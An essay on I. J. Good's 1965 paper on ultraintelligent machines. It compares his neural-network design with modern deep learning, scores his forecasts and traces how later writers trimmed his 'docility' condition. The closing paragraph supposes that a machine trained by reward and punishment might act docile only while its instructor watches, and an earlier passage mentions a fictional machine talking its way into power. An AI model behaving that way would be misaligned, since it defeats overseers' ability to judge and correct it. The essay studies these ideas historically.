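Most of the other researchers had narrower aims but more results. Samuel's program played real games, and Uttley's photocells responded to real shadows. Good had no program, device or theorem showing that a network of subassemblies would work, and his learning rule was less complete than Samuel's or Rosenblatt's.

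### The January 1963 meeting and early readers

Good presented some of this material in January 1963, in the artificial intelligence sessions of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' winter meetings. The institute published the papers in a volume called *Artificial Intelligence*. His 12-page paper was titled "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence", so he seems to have presented the argument about meaning and cost rather than the intelligence explosion.

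Two other papers from the volume influenced Good's. R. O. Winder spoke about threshold logic, which uses units that switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. He is Good's source for the claim that such sums can work better than the crude use of Bayes' theorem. P. Mueller spoke about networks of artificial neurons for recognising speech, and said at the meeting that a neuron in the cortex might have 300,000 synapses, whereas Good writes of "thousands". If each artificial neuron had that many filters, Good's ten dollars per neuron would allow a three-hundredth of a cent for each filter.

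At least one speaker in these sessions argued, much as Bowden had on television, that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person. Good took this as a sign that even highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

Good soon addressed a wider audience. According to *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016), Good argued in a 1965 *New Scientist* article, "Logic of Man and Machine", that a machine could eventually match or exceed human intelligence. Toon, who writes for the chip company Graphcore, also credits Good with helping to create HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). A photograph printed with the Banks interview shows Good at the studio during production with Fred Ordway, one of Kubrick's technical advisers, but it doesn't show what Good contributed.

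In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, and HAL's brain is the result. Good spends most of the 1965 paper trying to justify the use of an artificial neural network in his own design.

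## Whether the paper anticipated deep learning

In Clarke's novel, Good co-discovers neural networks that grow by themselves. Toon makes a similar claim about the real Good. He calls Good's remarks on reinforcement prescient and thinks the paper describes, in effect, how engineers now train networks by backpropagation. Toon's company sells parallel chips for neural networks, so he has a commercial reason to like a paper that calls for an ultraparallel machine.

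Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers, and the leading AI systems of 2026 depend on it. Good could have anticipated it by forecasting that large networks would be the route to intelligent machines, by describing how they would learn, or by influencing the people who built them. These claims need separate evidence, because a forecaster can be right about the route without knowing the method, and right about both without influencing the builders.

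### The bet on a large network

In his 1959 lecture, Good distinguished two ways to build an intelligent machine. One was to imitate the brain, and the other was to analyse intelligent activities and program a computer to perform them. Most researchers took the second approach. Good supported both, but pointed out that people might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

In the 1965 paper, Good also thought a network would spare its designers much of the work on semantics. If they relied on a canonical language, they would have to solve every problem of semantics first. A network would "largely take care of" semantics by learning as a child does, provided the designers chose the right design parameters, such as how densely to connect the neurons, and connected the network properly to its senses and limbs.

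This is probably his best forecast. Nobody programmed a theory of meaning into today's language models, but they translate, paraphrase and answer questions, and partly share representations between different wordings. His second condition proved unnecessary for much of this, because models learned it from text alone. But Good also wrote that a machine was unlikely to be good at language if its designers ignored semantic questions, which the designers of language models mostly did.

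Good guessed that a careless design with 10¹³ components might equal a good one with 10⁹, so size could partly replace ingenuity. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern attributes a similar idea to a few early neural network researchers and to more recent ones in deep learning. The idea is that intelligence needs only simple units and learning rules, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

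Later results support the direction of Good's guess. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's average prediction error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of adjustable connection strengths, when neither data nor computing power is the limit. Halving the error would take a model about 10,000 times as large, so size can make up for a worse design, but the increase has to be very large.

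The size of the trade-off is also plausible. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, a model 10,000 times as large needs 100 million times as much computation to train. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, about seventeen years of better methods would give the same gain as Good's extra components.

However, Good didn't consider how much experience a machine would need. He thought a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, or perhaps 200 million words. Recent language models train on more than ten trillion words and pieces of words, about 50,000 times as much. A carelessly designed machine given only a child's education would probably have failed, however many components it had. Good also insisted on some design, such as inhibition, rather than relying on size alone.

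Good also insisted that the machine, whatever its design, must be very good at ordinary language, partly to make it easier to teach and partly because he thought natural language, rather than formal logic, might be an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. He expected the machine to translate and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry at high speed. Language turned out to matter even more than he expected, since these networks now learn mainly from text.

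His plan to give the network a computer and a slower retrieval system also resembles later practice. By 2025 and 2026, many language models could write and run programs and search the web while working on a question. Good's reasons still apply, because a computer handles routine calculation better than a network does and the additions cost little compared with the network. But this was fairly easy to predict, since human researchers already used computers and libraries.

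Good guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could match the brain's recall. A single AI chip can have more than 10,000 arithmetic units, and the largest models train on many thousands of chips, so the hardware is ultraparallel. But the neural network exists only as numbers in the chips' memory, whereas Good imagined physical neurons with a computer attached.

Good was forecasting the first ultraintelligent machine, and no machine yet meets his definition, so strictly speaking the forecast is still open. But neural networks are far ahead of any other approach to building one.

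### Learning by local steps

Toon's comparison with backpropagation is much weaker. To train a network by gradient descent, a program measures the error in the network's output, works out how slightly strengthening each connection would change the error, and adjusts every connection a little to reduce it. Backpropagation calculates these effects efficiently by working backwards from the output.

Take a chain of two connections, with strengths of 0.5 and 4. An input of 1 gives an output of 0.5 × 4 = 2, but the right answer is 1. If the error is half the square of the difference, its rate of change is

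(2 − 1) × 4 = 4 for the first connection, and

(2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second.

Changing each connection's strength by a hundredth of its rate, in the direction that reduces the error, gives strengths of 0.46 and 3.995, and the output falls to 1.84.

Under Good's rule, both connections would tend to grow stronger because they helped neurons fire. Strengthening either one would raise the output and increase the error. Even if punishment reversed these changes, a single punishment for the whole machine wouldn't indicate that the first connection matters eight times as much as the second.

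Good proposed small changes and feedback, as Toon says, but the feedback didn't indicate how each connection should change, which is a serious gap in a large network. Suppose a machine makes a small random change to all its connections and keeps the change if its reward goes up. With five trillion connections, the number in Good's design, a typical change reduces the error less than a millionth as much as a gradient step of the same size.

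Good's random steps have a better modern parallel. He made them rare so that strengths wouldn't vary too quickly. A synapse with a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving up one step changes by a thousandth of a step on average. A modern program can usually just add the thousandth, but when engineers use numbers too coarse for such small changes, they sometimes do something very close to what Good did and round up or down at random so that the average comes out right.

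Good also argued for starting with a random network, because a large enough one would contain every network anyone would ever need, whereas planning might exclude some of them. Engineers now begin with random connection strengths but plan the wiring. Gwern suggests that large networks may work as collections of many smaller ones, whose average favours simple explanations. Good had a different explanation for why people favour simple hypotheses. He guessed that a simple hypothesis can reverberate in the brain all at once and so leaves a stronger trace.

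### Assemblies and transformers

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The table compares a typical one with Good's machine.

| | Good's machine | A typical language model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a connection | Rare random step after use | Small step calculated by backpropagation |
| Structure | Assemblies that reverberate and then break up | A fixed stack of layers |
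| Short-term memory | Subassemblies active for about ten seconds | All the text the model can attend to |
| First training | Reward and punishment, with senses and limbs | Predicting text |
| Later training | Conversation with an instructor | Reinforcement learning |
| Learning during use | Continual | Connections normally stay fixed |

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares each token with earlier ones and takes more information from the best matches. After the last layer, the model selects a new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

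Attention resembles Good's imaginary library more than his theory of the brain. Attention and the library both compare a request with every item at once, but the library retrieved the strongest match first, while attention blends the responses. This blending is closer to Good's probabilistic regeneration because it retains weaker candidates. Attention also keeps a separate record of each position in the text, so it avoids the problem that subassemblies had with repeated digits of pi.

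Good thought intelligence required an attention span of about twenty assemblies. He thought a somewhat longer span might improve on the brain, but that for a given equipment cost there must be a limit to the useful length. Some models can now attend to a million tokens, far more than he had in mind. But he was right that a longer span takes more resources, since comparing every token with all the earlier ones takes 190 comparisons for twenty tokens and about 500 billion for a million.

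Good expected the machine to learn partly from reward and punishment. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program finds correct, usually after a model has learned to predict text. But predicting text provides much more information than reward does. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, finding out which word came next provides up to about 15 bits, or 300 bits for a twenty-word sentence. A single reward or punishment for the whole sentence provides at most one bit.

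Good came close to the idea of training by prediction. He opens section 6 with the problem of recalling one word given several others. He adds that the discussion could cover words presented in sequence, and cites Claude Shannon's 1951 article on predicting English text. But he treats the problem as a simplified model of recall and doesn't suggest that a network could learn what words mean by practising it.

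Good's machine would keep learning for as long as it ran. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so what it reads in a conversation affects it only while the text is available to it. Of Good's five levels of memory, it has something like the attention span and the long-term store, but little in between unless other software saves notes for it.

One idea in the 1959 lecture describes something these models do. Good defined learning as modifying a procedure, based on experience, to improve it. In "type II" learning, a machine also improves its method of modifying the procedure. Gwern describes networks trained on many tasks as "meta-learners", which need fewer examples to learn a new task. A language model that picks up a task from a few examples in a conversation uses a learning method that its training produced.

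### Looking for influence

Evidence that Good influenced the people who built deep learning is hard to find. *A brief history of AI* (2021) starts with the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, Hebb's rule and SNARC, Minsky's learning machine with 40 artificial neurons. *Machine Learning in Psychometrics and Psychological Research* goes from Hebb to Rosenblatt's perceptron, and then to the revival of neural networks in 1986, when David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland published two volumes on parallel distributed processing, with contributions from Geoffrey Hinton. The accounts credit these steps to people other than Good.

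Good drew on early neural network research, since he cites Hebb, Rosenblatt and Minsky. Some later researchers may have read his paper without citing it, but they can't have learned backpropagation from it, because the paper doesn't contain it. There is also no documented link between the paper and the 1986 revival of neural networks or the transformer.

Machine learning researchers cite Good for other reasons. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) says that he popularised weight of evidence as a measure. It also reports his proof that, up to a constant, this is the only measure with certain desirable properties, such as that successive pieces of evidence add up. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) quotes what the 1965 paper says about the intelligence explosion.

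Good's clearest influence on language technology came from Turing's formula for rare events, which Good had published in 1953. Speech recognisers once commonly predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences, and many used the formula to allow for sequences missing from their training data. Neural language models later replaced these systems, so Good contributed more to the older method than to deep learning.

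Researchers on associative memory still use learning rules like Good's, but credit them to other people. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) cites several models from the 1970s and a later network by Lansner and Ekeberg. It also reports that Rochester and colleagues' simulated network of 69 neurons failed to form assemblies with sustained activity, but that more recent, more realistic simulations have succeeded. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* names other models of memory and behaviour that use cell assemblies, and traces them to Hebb.

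### The twentieth century and the ape

Good wrote in the paper that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but none was built. Muehlhauser (2016) lists this forecast with Good's others in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1962, Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978 and cost $10^(8.7 ± 1), or between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, a period that has also passed.

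Minsky was optimistic too. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). But many researchers were more cautious. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median was about 2014. Good expected a machine far above human level before then.

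In a 1952 article that he cites in the paper, Good proposed scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. By that rule, if "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, he gave 40 per cent to the outcome that occurred and lost 1.3 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit he would have lost by giving even odds. He did worse in forecasting that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. The Cray-1, among the fastest computers of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. If "surely" meant 95 per cent, he lost 4.3 bits. The lecture's forecast that a really useful artificial brain was "odds on" within a century could still come true by 2058, if today's systems do not already qualify.

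It is harder to judge Good's remark that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with an ape's intelligence. In 1962 he had thought the main problem was to match a small lizard, so by 1965 he expected the hard part to last much longer. He believed that a chimpanzee's cortex had almost as many neurons as a human's, which would make the step from ape to human look small.

If Good meant that machines would first become as capable as apes and then quickly learn the rest, he had the order wrong. Language models could write essays and solve difficult mathematical problems before any robot could climb, forage and look after itself as an ape does. If he meant that an ape's abilities are the harder part, this order is evidence in his favour. Language models could skip the ape stage because they learn from text by people who were already familiar with the world. Good's machine would have had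 to gain that familiarity itself.

### Hits chosen with hindsight

The strongest argument that Good anticipated deep learning is the size of the network he wanted. It would have five billion artificial neurons, compared with 40 in SNARC, an earlier neural network machine. He also expected a network to learn most of what its designers couldn't explain, at a time when most researchers were writing down rules.

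Minsky shared Good's hope that size would help. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, quotes Minsky's recollection of his "naive idea" that a big enough network, with enough memory loops, might get lucky and learn to imagine things. According to Liu, Minsky gave up on neural networks after the 1950s because he couldn't afford a few million neurons.

A long speculative work also has many chances to be right. A paper with twenty independent guesses, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being correct, has a 79 per cent chance of getting at least three right. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem was speculating in the same years, and *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with foreseeing language models, partly because of an "electronic bard" in a 1965 book. It also calls his 600-page *Summa Technologiae* rambling. Good's paper is shorter, but it includes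 miniature radios, an umbrella-shaped network and ultraintelligent whales, which his admirers seldom mention.

Good's calculation of inhibition assumed that a fifteenth of the cortex, or 6.7 per cent, was active at once. This is close to the share of parameters that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, uses for each token (37 billion of 671 billion, or 5.5 per cent). But Good elsewhere called it a great waste to have only a small proportion of a machine's components active, so the same model also conflicts with part of what he wrote.

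A fairer test would select claims by their place in the paper before checking how they turned out. On the first page, Good says that designing the machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. He expects the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and his subassembly theory to explain part of its behaviour. The prediction about circuitry looks successful. But deep learning advanced mainly through engineering and experiment, with only occasional help from brain research, and nobody has needed subassemblies to explain a language model's behaviour.

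## What later writers quoted, dropped and misread

Hardly anyone who cites Good's paper mentions subassemblies. Most readers know the paper from the first paragraph of section 2, which has five sentences. The first three begin with the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and end with the condition that the machine be docile. The last two are about science fiction. Good also cites three of his earlier works there, the oldest a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree. Later writers cut this paragraph in different places, and some of the cuts change what Good appears to have believed.

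### The quotations from 1993 to 2026

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted more of the paper than most. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) kept the first three sentences of the famous passage, including the condition. After an ellipsis he added Good's forecast, from the conclusions, that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The two extracts are 45 pages apart in the printed paper, so Vinge had probably looked at both the beginning and the end. His quotation stops partway through the forecast sentence, two sentences before Good names "a very large artificial neural net" as the likely means of building the machine. Vinge also left out the remark about science fiction, which is odd because he goes on to suggest that science fiction writers were the first to feel the idea's impact.

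Others ended the quotation earlier, before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) puts a full stop after "need ever make", where Good has a comma. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, ends the quotation at the same point. So do Awret's *Introduction* to a 2012 journal issue on Chalmers's article and some lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame.

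At least two of these writers seem to have relied on Chalmers. After the quotation, Awret explains the origin of the word "singularity" in a sentence almost identical to one of Chalmers's. The slides discuss Chalmers and credit him with the phrase "intelligence explosion", although it appears in the quotation from Good just above. They also give the author's name as "LJ Good", date his article to 1957 and print "surpass" as "sur- pass", with a hyphen left over from a line break. Whoever made them probably pasted the passage from a typeset page. Awret's introduction breaks the word in the same place.

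The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the famous passage "oft-quoted" in *Superintelligence* (2014) and, in an extract on the reading site Bookmate, kept its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* also includes the condition. A page of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth includes the paper's opening sentence but ends the famous passage before the condition.

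Two other texts mostly summarise Good's paper. One is the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement of plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The other is *The last invention*, the writer Nicholas Carr's response to the announcement on his blog, Rough Type. The table shows what each text keeps of Good's paper, either in the quotation or in the discussion around it.

| Text | Definition | Docility condition | Science fiction remark | Opening sentence | Brain theory |
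|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Awret, 2012 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| University of Cambridge, 2012 | No | No | No | In summary | No |
| Rough Type, 2012 | In summary | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Barrat, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Hebb and neural networks only |
| Bostrom, 2014, on Bookmate | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
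| Gray, 2023 | Yes | No | No | With a word changed | No |
| *Technological singularity*, 2026 copy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| University of Notre Dame, undated | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| organism.earth, undated | Yes | No | No | Yes | A remark on the brain's speed |

None of them keeps the science fiction remark or Good's reference to his earlier works, though one reprint of Vinge's essay marks where the reference stood. These cuts make the idea look newer than it was and more exclusively Good's. Good had pointed out that he had made the argument before and that science fiction writers had also had the idea. Chalmers supplies some of this history in a footnote on a 1932 story by John Campbell.

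### Barrat's two omissions

Barrat wrote in 2013 that the opening sentence and the docility condition "almost always get left out". The six texts above his in the table are the fairest test of that claim. Two of them include the condition and two include the opening sentence, at least in summary, but only Rough Type includes both. Of the four that reproduce the paragraph, one includes the condition and none includes the opening sentence.

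So Barrat was roughly right about the opening sentence but exaggerated about the condition. The main exception, and an important one, is Vinge's 1993 essay, which included the condition. According to Chalmers, this "influential" essay brought the word "singularity" into wider use. The copy on Ray Kurzweil's website, which also includes the condition, is titled *What is the Singularity?*

Seven of the twelve texts leave out the condition and five keep it. The seven aren't all independent, though. If Awret and the Notre Dame slides took their quotation from Chalmers, the seven omissions reflect only five separate decisions, and the split is five to five. Twelve texts, most of them easy to find online, can't show how often people drop the condition.

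Lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting the condition that the machine be docile, which takes up only 16 of the 89 words in the first three sentences of Good's paragraph. But a writer who wants only the argument for an intelligence explosion can reasonably stop before it. Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to get from machines more intelligent than any human to machines far more intelligent still, and the condition has no bearing on that step. He discusses separately whether the outcome would be good or bad. Good also omitted the condition in his conclusions, where he wrote that the machine will probably be the last invention. Vinge quotes the conditional version first and then this one.

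### When the cut changes the meaning

Gray's cut in the *New Statesman* does more damage. He was discussing the book in which Barrat complains about both omissions, yet he restored only one. He also changed "an ultraintelligent machine" in the opening sentence to "a super-intelligent machine". The new word does little harm by itself, since modern writers use "superintelligence" for much the same thing. But Gray's quotation goes on to define an "ultra-intelligent machine", so human survival seems to depend on one kind of machine while the definition covers another.

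The missing condition matters more, because Gray next says that Good had "radically altered his stance" by 1998. A reader who sees an unqualified promise followed by a prediction of extinction will think that Good went from complete confidence to despair. The condition shows that Good already allowed in 1965 that people might fail to control the machine.

Gray also quotes Good as writing that the machines "would need to" solve society's problems to make up for the ones they caused. He gives no source, and in the corresponding sentence of the 1965 paper Good wrote only that the machines "might also be able to solve them". Gray adds that Good had seen the Enigma machine save civilisation from Nazism, but Enigma was the German machine that Good had helped to defeat.

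The Cambridge announcement makes a similar contrast without quoting the passage. It reports that Good thought the "survival of man" depended on the machine, then says that some people are starting to ask whether technology will end humanity instead. Good had raised that question himself when he remarked, at most two pages after his opening sentence, that the human race might become redundant.

The announcement also places the paper in *New Scientist*, and CSER repeated the mistake in its own copy, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. The writer may have confused the paper with "Logic of Man and Machine", which Good published in that magazine the same year. The mistake matters a little because readers would not expect a magazine article to contain twenty pages on cell assemblies.

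### Print, transcription and scans

People may quote so little of the paper partly because it was once hard to get. Until the late 1990s, most readers would have needed a library that held the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*.

Robert Bradbury put a transcription of Good's paper on the web in September 1999 and last changed it that November. It runs from the title to the references, so anyone with an internet connection could read the survival claim, the docility condition and the theory of assemblies. Bradbury left notes in curly brackets where he was unsure of a number, a name or a reference. Several formulas are missing from the archived copy, so it is more useful for finding quotations than for following the mathematics. This may have contributed slightly to the neglect of the technical sections.

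Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, issued a three-page reprint in March 2005 and added it to its online repository in May 2019. The repository's abstract consists of the opening paragraphs of Good's paper. It includes the survival claim, the subassembly theory and the prediction of vast artificial neural circuitry, which later writers usually leave out. It does not include the part they quote, which defines the machine and describes the intelligence explosion. If the reprint reproduces the first three printed pages, it ends on the page where section 2 begins and includes at least the start of the famous paragraph.

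Scans of Good's printed paper also became available. The one on Gwern's website includes automatically recognised text, which has "Mmhines" for "Machines" and "%all" for "Recall" in the contents list, so a search for a section title may fail. The paper's catalogue entry on organism.earth does mention the subassembly theory, in a summary much fuller than the site's page of sayings.

There is little sign that quotations became fuller after 1999, as they should have if poor access had been the main reason they were short. Vinge, the only writer in the table from before that date, kept the condition, but only four of the nine texts dated 2010 or later did. One early text can't establish a trend, but Chalmers and Yudkowsky both cut the passage more than a decade after the whole paper had gone online.

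The famous paragraph's form is a better explanation. It contains its own definition, a premise and a striking conclusion, so it needs no introduction. A paragraph from section 6 would make sense only to someone who already knew what Hebb meant by an assembly and what Milner had found wrong with it. Writers also copy quotations from one another, so an early choice of where to end the quotation can spread without anyone checking the original.

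### Optimist or alarmist

Carr takes Good for an optimist. He calls the docility condition "a quick aside" and writes that Good didn't think the dark scenario likely. The first point is fair, since the condition is a subordinate clause that Good never develops. The paper contains no evidence for the second, as it gives no probability for a bad outcome. Carr also describes the machine as "improving our lives in unimaginable ways", but Good's word was "transform", which can mean a change for better or worse.

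Barrat presents Good as both an optimist and a pessimist. He first says that Good saw the ultraintelligent machine as an "inescapable and beneficial" milestone, and a few paragraphs later that Good knew it "could blow up in our faces". Good's forecast was only "more probable than not", which is much weaker than "inescapable". Barrat also writes that machines would meet all of people's needs after the intelligence explosion. But in the famous passage Good says only that people would no longer need to invent anything, and a society could have endless inventions and still leave many people poor.

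The passages that go against the optimistic reading come soon after the famous paragraph. In discussing price, Good says it is uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He also expects people to fear, respect and "perhaps even" love the machines, listing fear first. Vinge's complaint that Good doesn't pursue the most disturbing consequences is about right, because Good mentions that humanity may become redundant, then turns to whether machines could feel pain and never returns to the subject.

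Good was hardly an alarmist in 1965. He wanted somebody to build the machine early, and the only precaution he proposed was asking the machine how to control it. His 1970 article, in which a machine talks its way into power, is much better evidence of alarm. But wanting the machine built doesn't show that he thought it safe, because someone can favour a dangerous operation if the patient will probably die without it. The 1965 paper's opening sentence implies that he thought going without the machine was worse, but it doesn't indicate how large he thought the danger was.

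### Hardware growth

Later writers also commonly link Good to the growth of computing power. The Cambridge announcement notes that Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, set out Moore's law on the growing power of chips in the same year as Good's prediction. Good can't have relied on Moore's law, because he finished the amended version of his paper in May 1964 and Moore's article appeared in April 1965.

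Good expected faster and smaller components, but his argument for an intelligence explosion contains no rate of growth. He compared the speeds of computers and neurons to argue for an ultraparallel machine.

Vinge argued from progress in hardware, which he wrote had followed "an amazingly steady curve". He inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, most likely between 2005 and 2030. His date depended on how far computers were from matching the brain. At a 1992 workshop he describes, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case Vinge thought computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years to close a gap of 1,000 and about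 66 years to close a gap of ten billion. Neither figure affects Good's argument, which concerns what happens after someone has built the machine.

Chalmers separates the two ideas clearly. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one. In a "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, machines of human-level intelligence design faster processors, run on them and so finish the next design sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the total is

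2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In theory, the machines become infinitely fast after four years, though Chalmers points out that physical limits would end the speedup well before that. They only need to become faster, not better at designing things. Good's machines could take ten years over every generation and still become more intelligent each time. The two processes would reinforce each other, which may be why people treat them as one, but either could happen without the other.

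### Machines that rewrite themselves

Gray describes machines that "amend their programming" as they learn to improve themselves, and the Cambridge announcement equates Good's explosion with the point at which computers can write programs as well as people do. In the 1965 passage, however, an ultraintelligent machine designs other machines. Good mentions self-improvement only in the reply to the story about the machine that feared for its job, where the machine improves itself "by acquiring new equipment". The closest the paper comes to a machine changing its own program is learning, in which reinforcement gradually alters the strengths of artificial synapses.

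The difference affects how fast an explosion could go. A program that edits itself might test a new version within minutes, whereas somebody has to build the successor to a machine made of physical neurons. Ten generations of Good's $50 billion network would cost $500 billion, about two-thirds of US output in 1965. That figure is probably too high, because Good expected later machines to be more economical, but each generation would still have to be built in factories.

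Readers who picture self-editing software are updating Good's argument. If software is a kind of machine, designing better software is designing better machines, so the inference still works. But it is a mistake to attribute self-editing, or the speed that comes with it, to Good.

### The word "singularity"

Awret says that Good predicted "the coming of a technological singularity", and an older copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* says Good's model predicts that a superintelligence will "trigger a singularity". Barrat correctly notes that Good never used the term. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress. Vinge introduced the word in its present sense in a 1983 opinion article in the magazine *Omni*.

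History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* mixes Good's vocabulary with Vinge's by saying that Vinge called the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine the "Singularity". It also dates the *Omni* article to 1993, ten years too late.

Whether Good predicted a singularity depends on the definition. Chalmers uses the word for an intelligence explosion produced by Good's mechanism, so Good predicted one in that sense. Vinge means a point beyond which "our old models must be discarded" because people can no longer foresee what will happen. The famous paragraph doesn't mention this, but two sentences elsewhere in the paper come close. On the first page Good asks, about the machines that ultraintelligent machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the conclusions he says that the explosion will transform society in an unimaginable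 way. Vinge's quotation breaks off in the sentence just before that one, so it omits the words closest to his own idea.

### Whether the explosion argument needs the rest of the paper

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on his theory of the brain. Even if Hebb was wrong about assemblies and Good's subassemblies don't exist, a machine that surpassed every human intellect by some other means would still surpass people at designing machines. Any flaw in the next step, from better designers to an explosion, would apply to any kind of machine. In 2026, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues disputed Good's inference using a condition on elasticities that doesn't involve neurons.

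Good seems to have seen this himself. He applies the subassembly theory only to the first ultraintelligent machine and declines to guess how its successors will work. In the conclusions he hopes that the theory will contribute to psychology even if the first machine contains no large neural network. The works he cites for the intelligence explosion go back to 1951, well before the talks that led to this paper. A writer who wants only the argument for the explosion can therefore quote the paragraph alone without distorting that argument.

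The famous passage gives no reason to believe that anyone can build the first machine. Chalmers notices this gap and argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation will be intelligent. Good relies on his belief that a suitable network could learn semantics much as a child does. He says that the theory of assemblies is meant to provide "some at least intuitive justification" for this belief. Without the theory, the paper offers little support for the belief beyond the example of children, who do learn language but whose brains nobody had to design.

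Good's cost estimate also depends on the pages that later writers omitted. He multiplied a price per neuron by a number of neurons, assuming that the machine would be a neural network about the size of a brain and that it would save neurons by storing meanings instead of separate wordings. If storing separate wordings made the network ten times as large, the price would rise from a hundred billion dollars to a trillion.

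The forecast is harder to connect to the theory, because Good never uses the theory to calculate a date. But he makes his claim about the twentieth century in the same paragraph as the neural network, the radio links and the retrieval system, so he was presumably forecasting a machine of roughly that design. Vinge quoted the date without the design, so when the century ended with no such machine, his readers couldn't tell what had gone wrong. The failed forecast doesn't weaken the explosion argument, which includes no date, but it does count against Good's judgement of how soon people could build and train a large enough network.

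The pages on teaching matter most to writers interested in control, but those writers have quoted them least. Good makes docility a condition without explaining how a machine would become docile. The paper's only method for shaping a machine's behaviour is education by reward and punishment. Good doesn't connect this education with docility, but the paper offers nothing else that could make the machine docile. Since an instructor sees only behaviour, a machine trained this way might learn to give docile answers only while its instructor was watching. Barrat was right to restore the docility condition, but a reader who wants to know how Good's machine could have met it also needs the pages on teaching, which almost nobody quotes.
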